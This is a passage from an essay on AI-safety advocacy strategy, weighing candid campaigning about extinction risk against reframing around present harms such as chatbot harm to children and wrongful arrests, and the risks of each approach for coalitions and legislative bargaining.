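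Candor also prepares legislators better for bargaining. A senator who cared only about children had little reason to object to Blackburn's short-lived compromise with Cruz, while one who understood loss of control could have explained why the deal should also have protected New York's law on catastrophic risk.

The main objection to campaigning candidly about extinction is that few voters act on such warnings, which came last in both message tests. ControlAI persuaded one in three of the British politicians it first briefed to sign a statement, but politicians can sign without putting the subject ahead of what constituents ask for. If a candid campaign stayed small, industry lobbyists would also keep the advantage they have when few voters care about an issue.

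Part of this disagreement is about audiences, since a briefing allows more explanation than an advertisement. Advocates can reasonably start from different examples with different audiences, as long as neither would be surprised to learn what they told the other. The Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence recommends openly linking Hollywood writers' strikes and wrongful arrests to insiders' warnings about existential risk.

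### How each approach can go wrong

Reframing works badly if people discover a concealed motive. If a safety group joined a campaign for bereaved parents and a reporter found a memo describing chatbots as a way to get rules on frontier models, the parents would feel used, and the industry could dismiss the next warning about children as a trick. The group could avoid this by telling the parents about its motive at the start.

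Tying AI safety to popular causes can also make it partisan. Opposition to data centers crosses party lines among voters, but Democrats used it effectively against Republicans in the midterms. If safety advocates become associated with that fight, Republican legislators may stop listening to them. Stating the risks plainly doesn't prevent this, because one party can adopt that message just as easily, as Sanders's populist case for a superintelligence ban shows.

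Candid advocates run a particular risk of seeming to cry wolf. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticizes the public debate about AI for neglecting a basic principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Many justified warnings will therefore be about things that never happen. If researchers correctly put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, they will look wrong nine times out of ten. Successful safeguards make this worse, because nobody sees the disasters they prevent.

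Advocates can reduce the problem by giving probabilities instead of confident dates. They can also make claims that people can check sooner, such as how much of a company's research AI will be doing in a year. Forecasts about everyday harms, such as mass unemployment, have the same problem.

### Present harms as the real problem

Many people who campaign against AI's present harms care about those harms in their own right, not as a way to raise another subject. Police arrested Robert Williams for something he didn't do, and parents have lost their children. These people need help whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. From this point of view, the four-step argument has its priorities backward, because in it real victims are a means of preventing a disaster that may never happen.

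Some critics also suspect that companies benefit from talking about the future. In a master's dissertation on OpenAI's public statements, Avila argues that the company's emphasis on future threats may divert attention from bias, disinformation and economic disruption. Studying a company's statements cannot show whether readers then ignored those harms, but Hoes and Gilardi tested readers and found little sign of distraction. Their finding does not answer the moral objection, because an ally can exploit a family's story even if doing so brings it more attention.

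The remedies also look much better than they do in the table when they are judged by what they were meant to do. A crisis referral that saves one teenager has succeeded, even if nobody learns anything about internal models from it. Enforcing rules on present harms may help with later ones too, because officials who have never made an AI company fix a chatbot will have little experience to draw on when they need to stop something more dangerous.

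*Big Bang, Low Bar* recommends a community that includes people with both short-term and long-term concerns. Such a community would be hardest to hold together during negotiations. If Congress offered to require audits of frontier models in return for ending families' right to sue over chatbots, a safety group would be tempted to accept, and the families would have good reason to feel betrayed if it did. The groups could agree in advance not to support any deal that sacrifices another group's main demand, though each might then have to turn down a law it badly wanted.
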